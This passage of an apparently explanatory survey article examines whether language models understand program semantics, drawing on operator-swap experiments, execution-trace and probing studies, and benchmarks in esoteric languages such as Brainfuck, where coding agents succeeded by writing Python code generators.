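Most models could read the notation, since they matched individual rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly. New symbols should be at least as hard to look up as swapped ones, so the larger drop for swapped operators in the first three models suggests that the usual meanings of `+` and `<` interfered. People would probably make such mistakes too, but less than 98% of the time.

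Gemini's success didn't extend to long programs. On randomly generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines, it scored 69% with normal rules, 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped operators. The score with normal rules shows that length alone was a problem, but swapping operators also lowered its score far more than it did on short programs.

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, used the same language for an easier task, in which models only had to decide whether a program would run and, if not, which rule it broke. On short programs the median drop was 19 points for swapped operators and 32 for new symbols, the reverse of the earlier pattern. But two of the three strongest models still dropped more with swapped operators. One of them, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, scored 99% with normal rules, 98% with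 new symbols and 77% with swapped operators under one notation. Unfamiliar symbols may be hard for weaker models whether or not old meanings interfere.

The scoring was also strict. In one case DeepSeek-Qwen correctly identified the error but was marked as failing because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. This study tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest models in the earlier study date from 2025, so neither study shows how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

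### Other causes of a drop

Wu and colleagues attribute a drop in performance to a model's dependence on the usual rules only if the altered task is about as hard as the original. Zhang and colleagues had four experienced programmers check this for code rewriting. The programmers judged 91% of the MBPP+ pairs and 79% of the BigCodeBench pairs similar in difficulty, and the rest were split almost evenly between harder and easier. Added difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the large drop on BigCodeBench, although tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model. A tester can also correct for added difficulty by making the same kind of change to unfamiliar programs, as Yang and colleagues did.

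An altered problem can also be ambiguous. *SPARK* (2026), a system that rewords programming problems, usually preserved their meaning. But when it turned instructions into questions, it preserved the meaning in just under 80% of cases, partly because a question can leave the model to choose details that the instruction had fixed. A model that fails such a problem may still have understood it. Nearly every kind of rewording also raised the scores of three models on LiveCodeBench, though some of the gain may have come from another part of SPARK, which compares candidate programs with one another.

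In the CRUXEval experiment, some altered inputs made programs stop with an error instead of returning a value. Models did much worse on these cases with the benchmark's standard prompt, and *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* reports some evidence that different prompts helped. Part of the failure may therefore have come from difficulty reporting errors rather than predicting them. However, the new prompts lowered GPT-5.2's scores on the original problems.

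An error that looks like reversion can have another cause. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 edit programs in compiled form, the strings of bits that a processor runs. It succeeded in 989 of 1,000 runs. In eight of the 11 failures, it wrote the new subtraction and comparison correctly but kept the original program's final condition, which treats the numbers as signed (able to be negative). The original program was in the prompt, so the model didn't need to remember it from training. On part of the study's tasks, Opus succeeded in 191 of 200 runs with only the bits and in all 200 with a readable list of the instructions. In separate control runs that gave the bytes in hexadecimal, a more compact notation, it succeeded in 194 of 200. The error seems to come from the difficulty of reading raw machine code.

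Finally, an alteration can go against a sensible convention. In one of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' examples, the function is called `print_len` and its description reads "Print the length of x". Hardly anyone would swap `print` and `len` before writing such a function, so a model that predicts likely text should give the ordinary version a higher probability. The probability test therefore partly measures how unusual the swap is. This is a weaker explanation for the chat models' errors, because they were asked to choose the correct program.

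*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) tested how well models describe functions that contain a small planted change. GPT-5.2 detected 85.3% of the changes, compared with 49.3% for GPT-4, and frequently identified them as errors. Both models often mentioned the change but still described the function as if it did what it was originally meant to do.

That is sometimes the more useful answer. If `count_over_5` contains `>=`, a programmer would want to know that the function is meant to count numbers over 5 and that the operator looks like a mistake. But the code returns 3 for `[3, 5, 5, 7]`, so 1 is still a wrong prediction of its output.

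## Do models represent what a program does?

Researchers can also test whether a model understands existing code. They ask the model what the code will do, look for the program's state in the model's internal activity, or train the model on a program's text and test whether it can then execute the program.

### Running a program by hand

This loop, slightly shortened, is the solution to a contest problem. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) uses it as an example:

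```python
cnt0 = cnt1 = ans = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        dp0, dp1 = 1, cnt0 + cnt1
    else:
        dp0, dp1 = cnt1, cnt0 + 1
    ans += dp1
    cnt0, cnt1 = dp0, dp1
print(ans)
```

To trace it for the string `00110`, a person writes down the variables after each character:

| Character | cnt0 | cnt1 | ans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
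| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. Tracing it takes care but no idea of what the program is for.

CRUXEval, which made predicting outputs a standard test in 2024, has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. It also tests whether models can find an input that produces a given output, which can be easier because any input that works is correct. For example, the string `1` makes the loop above print 1. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) tests both forward and backward reasoning about programs. On the most complex of its three sets, xAI's Grok 4 got 55.3% of the forward questions right and 93.6% of the backward ones.

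The benchmark that includes the loop above has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard contest problems. The models couldn't run code or use any other tool. Each case has a question about the output for a shorter run and another for a longer run of the same program. Two more questions ask for the values of several variables during the longer run, one at a set point inside a loop and one just after it. These are some of the results, in percent:

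| Model | Reasoning | Short run | Long run | Inside loop | After loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Reasoning made the biggest difference, probably because it lets a model write out something like the table for `00110`. Models did worse on longer runs overall, with the longer input changing 528 answers from right to wrong and only 147 from wrong to right. But the longer input also changed which branches the program took and how large the numbers became, so length may not be the only cause. The questions about variables also ask for several values at once, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong.

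The hardest cases used a routine from the Python library NetworkX that routes flows through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions about it, and the other six model settings answered none.

A right answer doesn't have to come from tracing. The longer input for the loop above is `01` repeated 501 times. If i is the number of the step, odd steps add i − 1 to `ans` and even steps add 2, so the total is

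(0 + 2 + 4 + … + 1000) + 501 × 2 = 250,500 + 1,002 = 251,502

A solver that notices this needs one line of arithmetic, while one that traces the loop needs 1,002 steps. The first is much closer to abstract modelling, but the benchmark scores both the same.

### Right outputs, wrong steps

*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict a program's intermediate values as well as its outputs. It used 255 working solutions, written by language models, to 60 problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. When answering directly, GPT-5 predicted every output of every solution correctly for 84.6% of the problems, but it answered only 19.0% of the questions about intermediate values correctly. The latter figure rose to 64.9% when it was told to reason step by step.

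Gao and colleagues call this "superficial execution" and conclude that models often rely on shortcuts. That is a bit harsh, because the questions about intermediate values were deliberately aimed at nested loops and complicated conditions, so they may just be harder. Some shortcuts are also signs of understanding. Someone who recognises a sorting function can give its output by sorting the list, without knowing any intermediate states. That person has a model of what the function does, arguably a more abstract one than a trace. The risk is reversion, where they still give the sorted list after somebody has changed the function so that it no longer quite sorts.

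In the same study, models typically did best on code from their own model family and second best on OpenAI's. Some solutions being simpler than others can't fully explain this, because the easiest code differed from model to model. If a model represented a program independently of its text, it shouldn't do better on code in a familiar style.

### Questions about every input

A trace covers one run of a program, but an abstract model should also support conclusions about all runs, such as that two programs are equivalent. For example, `x > 5` and `x >= 6` are equivalent if `x` must be a whole number, but not if it can be 5.5. One input is enough to show that two programs differ, but if there are infinitely many possible inputs, no number of matching outputs can prove that they are equivalent. *EquiBench* (2025) asked 17 models whether the programs in each of 2,400 pairs were equivalent. Half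 of the pairs were, so always answering yes would score 50%.

Loop invariants also hold on every run. In the contest loop, `cnt0 + cnt1` always equals the number of characters read so far, because reading either a 0 or a 1 increases the sum by one. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* includes a small pilot that gave models a correct invariant to help them predict outputs, but didn't establish any benefit. The pilot tested whether models could use an invariant, which is easier than finding one.

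The evidence is better on termination, which means whether a program eventually stops on every input. *CWM* (2025), which introduces Meta's Code World Model, tests this with 230 small Python programs, half of which always stop. For the others, the model must supply an input that makes the program run forever. Code World Model and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B both scored about 94% with reasoning. Without reasoning, they scored 37% and 49%, no better than answering "it stops" every time.

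The programs are translations of public problems from software verification, so the models may have seen the originals. But if they had memorised which programs stop, they should have done better when answering directly. The result is good evidence that reasoning models can draw conclusions about every run of a small program. Meta's researchers warn that the result may not hold for large codebases.

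### Reading a model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from them, such as which way a robot is facing. The simplest probes are linear. For a yes-or-no question, such a probe computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations and w and b are fitted to examples. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain the fact in a form that a very simple formula can extract.

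In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch on programs in Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. Each training text had five pairs of grids followed by a program of 6 to 10 commands. The commands turned the robot left or right, moved it forward, or made it pick up or put down a marker. Each pair showed the grid before and after the program ran, but the training texts never showed the grid between commands. By the end of training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

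As the model wrote each program, probes predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing an obstacle. A linear probe averaged 63.2% accuracy across these three facts, and a small two-layer neural network averaged 82.3%.

However, the probe might be doing the work itself. If the activations contained only a list of the commands so far, a probe could learn to execute them. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meaning of the commands but left the model and its activations alone. In one version, left and right swapped. In the other, every command got a new meaning, so that "move", for example, meant "turn left". They then trained new probes to read where the robot would be under the new rules. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new rules should be as easy to learn as the real ones. The accuracies, in percent, were:

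| Probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Neural network, one layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Neural network, two layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the real rules, which is decent evidence that the model represented the robot's actual state. But the two-layer probe still reached 76.1% with rules the model had never seen, so the probe must have computed much of the answer itself. The raw 82.3% therefore overstates what the model represents. The programs also had no loops or conditions.

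Jin and Rinard also conclude that the model represented states that its program had not yet reached. Their best probe predicted the state two commands ahead with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for a baseline that takes the exact current state and predicts no change. For one command ahead, the probe did worse than the baseline, at 79.2% against 83.9%. The comparison favours the baseline because the probe lacked exact information about the current state, but the evidence that the model represented future states is still weak.

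*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) makes a similar but bolder claim about much larger models. The researchers ran two open models as agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and trained linear probes to predict whether the current version of the code would pass the tests. The best probe had an AUC of 0.83. Other probes did better than chance at predicting the outcome of edits up to about 25 steps ahead.

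When Silva and colleagues shuffled the labels, the probes fell to chance, so the signal was in the activations. But it may not have been about the program. The agents ran tests and read the results, and some tasks were easier than others, so a probe could use test results or task difficulty without the model representing how the code works. The look-ahead result has a further problem, because the median run had only two edits and a program's test results stay the same between edits. A probe can therefore often predict the result 25 steps ahead from the current one.

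### Present in the model but not usable

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use it in *From Brewing into Resolution*. They gave 16 open models short Python programs whose output is a single digit. At each layer, they used a linear probe to try to read the answer. They then copied the last token's activations into a new run, where the prompt contained the question but not the code, and ran the remaining layers. If the model produced the right digit, it could use the information in those activations.

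In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the answer was readable an average of 10.7 layers before it was usable, over a third of the model's depth. A probe can be right by luck at an early layer, but the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required it to be right at two or three layers in a row.

In some programs, the answer never became usable. When functions called each other three deep instead of one, the share of programs in which a usable answer formed and survived to the output fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, although the probe could still read the answer at about the same layer. In others, a usable answer formed but later layers overwrote it. Copying the earlier activations back at a later layer restored the right answer in 47.8% of these cases.

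The difference also depended on how the code was written. Chen and colleagues compared loops with versions that wrote out every repetition. The answer became readable at about the same point in both, but it became usable less often in the written-out versions. For one type of program, they copied the output of part of two late layers from the model's run on the loop into its run on the written-out version. This corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers, while copying from an unrelated program corrected none.

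These experiments are better evidence than probes alone because they test how changing the activations affects the answer. They cover only tiny programs, and only models that answer without written reasoning. Within those limits, they show that a model can represent a program's result and still give the wrong answer.

### Learning a function from its source

In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to run a function by training on its source code, without seeing any inputs and outputs. They generated 1,000 Python functions that turn one whole number into another using loops, conditions and arithmetic, and used 200 of them in the main experiment. The model trained on the source code and 30 worked examples for each of 100 functions, and on only the source code for the other 100. They then tested the model by giving it the name of a source-only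 function and an input, without showing the code again.

The training used two kinds of loss, a number that training tries to make small:

source loss = −log p(source | name)

answer loss = −log p(answer | name, input)

Only the first kind applied to the test functions, so nothing in the training directly rewarded the model for computing their results.

The models scored zero before training because the functions were new. Training on the first group alone, or on the source code of the second group alone, raised their scores little or not at all. When Qwen3-14B trained on the first group and then on the source code of the second, it answered 37% of the test questions correctly. It had apparently learned from the first group how source code relates to results, and applied this to functions it had seen only as source code. After training on the first group, training on one piece of source code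 helped it about as much as training on up to 100 worked examples of the same function.

The reverse order also worked. The model first learned the source of all the functions and then practised running the first group. For this second stage, reinforcement learning was better than copying worked answers.

The model may just be reciting the source and then tracing it, although that would still be more than reciting an answer. Models also got some answers right without writing out any steps, though fewer. An experiment with ciphers is more convincing. Cook and colleagues invented three variations on classic ciphers, which move letters along the alphabet by a chosen amount, and trained GPT-4o either on their source code or on examples in which certain shifts were much more common than others. The model trained on examples got worse when the shift varied, while the one trained on source code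 was less affected, as you would expect if it had learned the rule.

Results were weaker on tasks that depended less on code. Models had more difficulty learning from the same functions written in plain English, though the gap was smaller for larger models. The researchers also used 702 LeetCode problems, with 500 for practice and 100 for the test. The full training order again produced the best results, but the models already scored well without it, so this is weaker evidence about learning new programs.

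Even in the main experiment, Qwen3-14B was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, and models ran functions more reliably when the prompt included the source code. A model may store a function's text in its parameters but be unable to run it, just as its activations may contain an answer that it cannot output.

### Training on what programs do

Meta's Code World Model was trained far more directly on what programs do when they run. It has 32 billion parameters, and its training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. A trace lists each line that the computer runs and the resulting values of the variables, like the table for `00110`. On CRUXEval, the model had to predict outputs without running the code. It answered 87.7% of the output questions correctly when it first wrote a trace, and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language, which took more than twice as many tokens.

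*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines where the model fails. Strings made up 46% of the outputs on CRUXEval but 73% of the model's wrong answers. When Rahmani nested five functions inside one another, the model was always right for numbers, lists and several other data types, but only 25% of the time for strings. It averaged 95.3% on single string functions, so if its errors were independent, it would have scored about 79% (0.953⁵) on five. Rahmani attributes the gap to tokenisation. The characters `-.` form a single token alone but belong to different tokens inside `a-.-.b`, so the model can fail to find them there. This is a problem with how the model processes text, and it is little evidence about whether the model represents what loops and conditions do.

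Another test repeatedly shuffled the values of five variables. The model's accuracy collapsed on runs of more than 64 steps, mostly because it wrote the wrong next command. When Rahmani supplied the right command at each step, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. So it could update the variables but lost track of which command came next. This is still a failure to simulate the program, because a program's state includes which line runs next.

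Learning to simulate programs also didn't make Meta's models better at fixing them. In an experiment with 8-billion-parameter versions, adding traces to the training data raised accuracy on CRUXEval's output questions from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the score on SWE-bench Verified went from 18.6% to 18.4%. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so the experiment could have missed a gain of a point or two, but not one close to the 29-point gain on CRUXEval. Adding records of agents working on software raised the SWE-bench score to 22.1%.

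Austin and colleagues had already seen the reverse in 2021, when their models could write programs but could not predict what programs would output. This still happens in newer models. In Gao and colleagues' test, language models wrote all the working solutions, yet GPT-5 got about a third of the intermediate values wrong even when it reasoned step by step.

A programmer can write the contest loop and prove that `cnt0 + cnt1` goes up by one on each iteration, yet be unable to trace 1,002 steps by hand without a mistake. Failing a long trace is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an abstract representation of the program. Passing is also weak evidence that it has one, because a Python interpreter traces every program correctly without representing what any of them is for.

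## Can models program in languages they have hardly seen?

Another kind of test keeps the problem the same but changes the programming language, as in the earlier example of a bracket checker for a language without lists. To succeed, a model has to separate the algorithm from the details of Python.

Researchers call a task out of distribution if it differs from the training data in a way they can specify, such as its programming language. They call it transfer when a model succeeds on a new kind of task because of something it learned from other tasks.

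The languages in these tests are mostly esoteric. *Esoteric Languages*, a set of course notes from Loyola Marymount University, describes such languages as unconventional and not meant for practical use. The most popular are probably Brainfuck and Befunge, both from 1993, according to Esolang wiki's *Esoteric programming language*.

### A small program in Brainfuck

Urban Müller designed Brainfuck to have the smallest possible compiler (a program that translates source code into something a computer can run). Its memory is a row of cells called the tape. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The language has only eight commands. `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, `,` reads a character and `.` prints one. Commands between `[` and `]` repeat until the current cell is zero.

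This is a complete program:

```
,>++[<+>-]<.
```

If the user types `5`, the computer stores it as its character code, 53. The program then runs like this:

| Commands | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| `,` | 53 | 0 |
| `>++` | 53 | 2 |
| `[<+>-]`, first pass | 54 | 1 |
| `[<+>-]`, second pass | 55 | 0 |
| `<.` | 55 | 0 |

It prints `7`, the character with code 55. The loop's invariant is that the two cells always add up to 55.

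The program seems to add two, but if the user types `9`, it prints `;`, the character with code 59. A Brainfuck program that adds properly has to convert digits to numbers, carry, handle minus signs and results above 255, and convert the result back to digits.

Befunge-98 is awkward in a different way. A program is a grid of characters, and a pointer moves across it in four directions while a stack holds the numbers. Adding two whole numbers is easy with `&&+.@`, which reads them, prints their sum and stops, though it also prints a space that an exact comparison could reject. Loops and branches are harder because the programmer has to lay them out as paths on the grid.

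### Near zero without tools

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 problems in five esoteric languages. These are Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace (where only spaces, tabs and line breaks count), Unlambda (which has functions but no variables) and Shakespeare (whose programs look like plays). Sharma and Chopra released the benchmark in March 2026 and have since revised it.

The problems come in four tiers of 20. The easy ones include adding two integers and reversing a string. The third tier includes a checker for one kind of bracket, and the fourth includes one for several kinds. A program must pass all six tests for its problem.

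Sharma and Chopra tried five prompting methods on five models: GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. The simplest supplied only the language's documentation and the problem, and another added three solved examples. In the other three, the model could revise its program up to five times after seeing the test results. It worked alone in one, with advice from a second model in another, and from a plan in pseudocode in the third.

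GPT-5.4 and Gemini solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. The table shows the best score that any model achieved in each language, along with the number of GitHub repositories tagged with that language:

| Language | Tagged repositories | Documentation only | Any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% |
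| Befunge-98 | 86 | 6.2% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The 11.2% corresponds to nine solved problems, all easy. No model solved anything above the easy tier in any of the five languages, so none could write even the simpler bracket checker. Drawing eight samples per problem instead of one barely helped.

Solved examples barely helped either, raising the number of solved problems across all models and languages from 26 to 31 out of 2,000. This is a gain of 0.25 percentage points, although *EsoLang-Bench* reports an average gain of 0.8. An earlier version of its abstract concluded that examples mostly activate what a model learned in training and don't teach it anything new.

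The paper's main text says the examples reveal no solutions to the test problems, but its appendix lists three of the 80 test problems as the examples. If they stayed in the prompt when those problems came up, a model could have scored 3.8% by copying. But GPT-5.4 scored only 2.5% on Brainfuck with examples, and every model scored zero on Whitespace.

The zeros on Whitespace are suspicious for another reason. Sharma and Chopra attribute them to visible characters in the models' answers, such as introductory remarks in English, which made the interpreter (the program that runs the code) reject the whole answer. But the same paper explains elsewhere that Whitespace is supposed to ignore visible characters. The spaces in an English sentence would still count as commands, so those answers would probably have failed anyway. Either way, a model could score zero for adding remarks in English, however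 well it knew the language.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's answers were at least valid programs. It typically recognised the algorithm but made mistakes translating it, for example by moving the Brainfuck pointer one cell too far.

### Near perfect with tools

In June 2026 the same group reported almost the opposite result. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same 80 problems to six agents that could edit files and run code. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. These are the shares of problems solved, in percent:

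| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 |

The results were stable. Each agent attempted the problems in each language three times, and the number it solved never varied by more than two. When Opus and GPT-5.4 ran in a different harness on Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they solved at most two fewer problems.

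The six agents were much closer together on SWE-bench Verified, with published scores from 73.0% to 79.6%. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8%, within two points of GPT-5.4. Performance on familiar Python projects was therefore a poor guide to how well an agent would program in an unfamiliar language.

### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents often didn't write Brainfuck or Befunge-98 at all. They wrote a program in Python that produced the code, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. This minimal generator for Brainfuck shows the idea:

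```python
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code, self.pos = "", 0
    def go(self, cell):
        step = cell - self.pos
        self.code += ">" * step if step > 0 else "<" * -step
        self.pos = cell
    def add(self, source, target):
        self.go(source); self.code += "["
        self.go(target); self.code += "+"
        self.go(source); self.code += "-]"
```

Calling `add(1, 0)` produces `>[<+>-]`, which contains the loop from the small program above. Calling `add(9, 2)` on a new object produces the same loop with seven steps in each direction. The person or model using the class no longer has to count arrows. The value `pos` must always match the real pointer, so whoever writes the generator has to recognise that the loop finishes on the cell where it started.

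Opus 4.6 began using Python to generate Brainfuck after a handwritten program failed. It had written the first three programs by hand, each at most 115 characters long. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, its handwritten program was 1,884 characters long and failed the tests. Although the prompt had not suggested a generator, Opus then built a Python library that tracked the pointer, assigned cells to named values and stored numbers as decimal digits with a sign. The library produced a program of 24,500 characters, which passed, and Opus kept using it for later problems.

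The records of a separate, less strict session show Opus adapting algorithms to the tools it had. To find the least common multiple of two numbers a and b, it reused its earlier code for the greatest common divisor and chose to divide a by that divisor before multiplying by b, which keeps the intermediate number smaller. For a problem about rotated strings, it considered the textbook method, which searches for one string inside a doubled copy of the other. Searching is hard in Brainfuck, so it planned to try each rotation in turn instead. A model only transcribing a stored solution would have no reason to make either change.

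### What happens without generators

To see how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues banned them. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

| Agent | Python generator | JavaScript generator | Rust generator | No generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 |

Both agents also did much worse on Befunge-98 without generators. The generator's language mattered little by comparison. GPT-5.4's three generators for the addition problem had the same structure, with named cells, a small set of basic operations, and the same steps for reading, comparing and combining the numbers. This suggests that GPT-5.4 had a plan that didn't depend on any one language.

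However, to enforce the ban on generators, Sharma and colleagues took away the agents' access to the shell, the command line through which the agents normally ran the interpreter. They don't explain how the agents then tested their programs. In a separate experiment, Opus did better when it could run the interpreter more often, so some of the drop may come from reduced testing.

The remaining scores are still impressive compared with those in the first study. Only 20 of the problems are easy, so scores of 27 and 29 must include some harder problems, none of which any model had solved a few months earlier. The strongest agents could write a fair amount of Brainfuck directly.

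### Advice and working code

The weaker agents may have failed because they never thought of using a generator, or because they couldn't build one. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving them two kinds of help. The first was written advice that summarised Opus's methods, including how to lay out cells, store decimal numbers and test programs. The second was the same advice plus a small library of code from the strong agents' sessions, which contained no solutions to the problems. These are the numbers solved out of 80:

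| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the middle two agents could follow the idea but couldn't build the code to carry it out. The Brainfuck results support this, but the Brainfuck library included decimal arithmetic and printing, which make up most of what many of these problems require. An agent that has them is mainly writing Python that calls a library, which models have had plenty of practice doing. Sonnet solved 64 problems, the same number as Opus, but its result is weaker evidence that it understood Brainfuck, because Opus had to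 build the tools first.

The Befunge-98 results don't fit the explanation as well, because the library there had no code for building generators, only a simulator for running Befunge programs. The agents could already run Befunge programs with the benchmark's own interpreter, so GPT-5.4 mini's rise from 15 to 64 is surprising. The paper doesn't establish the cause, but the simulator's source code may have described the language more exactly than the documentation did, or made it easier to run many tests at once.

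Haiku stayed near the bottom even with both the advice and the code. More runs of the interpreter didn't help it either.

### Why the scores reversed

GPT-5.4 had the same highest reasoning setting in both studies, so the change in its scores must come from the set-up:

| | First study | Agent study |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can write | One program in the target language | Any files, including Python scripts |
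| Running its code | Not at all, or once per draft | As often as it likes |
| Drafts per problem | One, or up to six with feedback | Any number, with three submissions |
| Feedback from official tests | None, or all inputs and expected outputs | Results only |
| Work kept from earlier problems | None | All files |
| Output limit | 32,000 tokens per answer | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |

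The first study was easier in one respect. Its feedback methods showed the model the official inputs and expected outputs, so a program could have passed by hard-coding the answers. The agents, by contrast, had to write their own tests.

Brainfuck is the best language for separating the effects of the other differences. GPT-5.4 solved two problems from the documentation alone and five with feedback. As an agent, it solved 29 with generators banned and 79 with them allowed. Generators, along with any testing the ban also prevented, therefore account for up to 50 of the additional problems. The rise from five to 29 must have other causes. The agents could take more turns and look back at earlier work, and their reference card included ready-made snippets for common operations and a warning that digits arrive as character codes.

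The agent study's card may also have been more accurate. The first paper prints a play with the line "You are 72." as an example of a verified Shakespeare program, but the card gives the same line as an example of invalid code.

The output limit could also have affected the results. Opus's program for adding two integers was 24,500 characters long, and Brainfuck code probably splits into many short tokens. If the limit also covered GPT-5.4's reasoning, as such limits often do, the model may sometimes have had too few tokens left to write the program.

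The reversal on Whitespace is easier to explain. Apart from its invisible characters, Whitespace is a fairly ordinary language with a stack, labels and jumps, and an agent can write the instructions in letters and have a script turn them into spaces and tabs. Opus built an 84-line translator of this kind before attempting the first problem. Haiku, which solved almost nothing in the other three languages, reached 81.3% on Whitespace.

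### Does a generator count as abstraction?

A sceptic could say that the agents avoided the test. It used Brainfuck to take Python away, but the agents used Python to generate the Brainfuck code. Once a generator has operations for adding, copying and branching, the rest of the work looks like everyday programming. Only a few short loops are unfamiliar, and the reference card supplied several of them. Brainfuck generators aren't a new idea either, so the agents may have remembered the approach from training.

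But human programmers also avoid writing in low-level languages whenever they can, which is why they use compilers. A compiler has to preserve what a program does while changing all of its text, so people can only write a correct one if they have a correct model of both languages. An agent that tracks the pointer, reserves cells for a carry digit and fixes the generator instead of patching its output is clearly working with the program's state rather than with familiar strings of symbols.

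The reply seems stronger than the objection on whether the agents model programs abstractly, because a generator very cleanly separates what a program does from its text. But a generator is weaker evidence that a model can work inside an unfamiliar language. The scores of 27 and 29 are more relevant to that ability, and they are far from perfect.

Those scores probably also understate what the agents understood, much as failures on long traces do. To write thousands of Brainfuck symbols by hand, an agent must count pointer moves exactly, because one mistake breaks the program.

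### Unfamiliar or just difficult

Sharma and Chopra chose these languages because they are rare, but esoteric languages are also deliberately difficult. The course notes from Loyola Marymount University list Whitespace under "evil languages", next to Malbolge, whose designer wanted it to be almost impossible to program in. Sharma and Chopra name Malbolge as a candidate for a future version of the benchmark. A model could score low in such a language because it had seen too little of it, or because the language is hard for anyone.

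They answer this objection in an appendix, arguing that difficulty alone doesn't make leading models collapse. AI systems reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, found a faster way to multiply certain matrices after 56 years without progress, and solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models also do well in Rust, which has less public code than Python. In a test with increasingly nested mathematical functions, scores declined gradually instead of dropping straight to zero. They conclude that the main cause is probably scarce training data, along with developers' lack of incentive to train on these languages. They concede that proving this would require inventing a language of matched complexity and controlling how much of it appears in the training data.

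Most of this doesn't address the objection, which is that the languages make easy problems laborious. Models' ability to solve hard mathematical problems isn't in dispute, and the 80 problems aren't hard. A gold medallist in mathematics might also get addition wrong in Brainfuck. Rust is a poor comparison because it is both more common than Brainfuck and far more convenient. In its description of the dataset, the same paper even says that the languages' exotic design matters more than their rarity.

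The repository counts also don't fit well with the idea that models struggle in these languages because training data is scarce. Befunge-98 had the highest scores despite having fewer tagged repositories than Whitespace or Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra still group it with Brainfuck as a better-resourced language, because models fail in both mainly through faulty logic rather than invalid code. Tags are a rough measure, and Befunge may be better known than its count suggests. But it also has built-in commands for reading and printing whole numbers, which Brainfuck lacks, and this could explain the difference between the two even if training data played no part.

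The agent study is the best evidence that scarce training data isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5.4 scored near zero without tools and near 100% with them, and nothing suggests that it had received more training in these languages. Either its existing training was enough, or a page of documentation supplied what was missing. Scarce data may still explain why it wrote Brainfuck so badly without tools.

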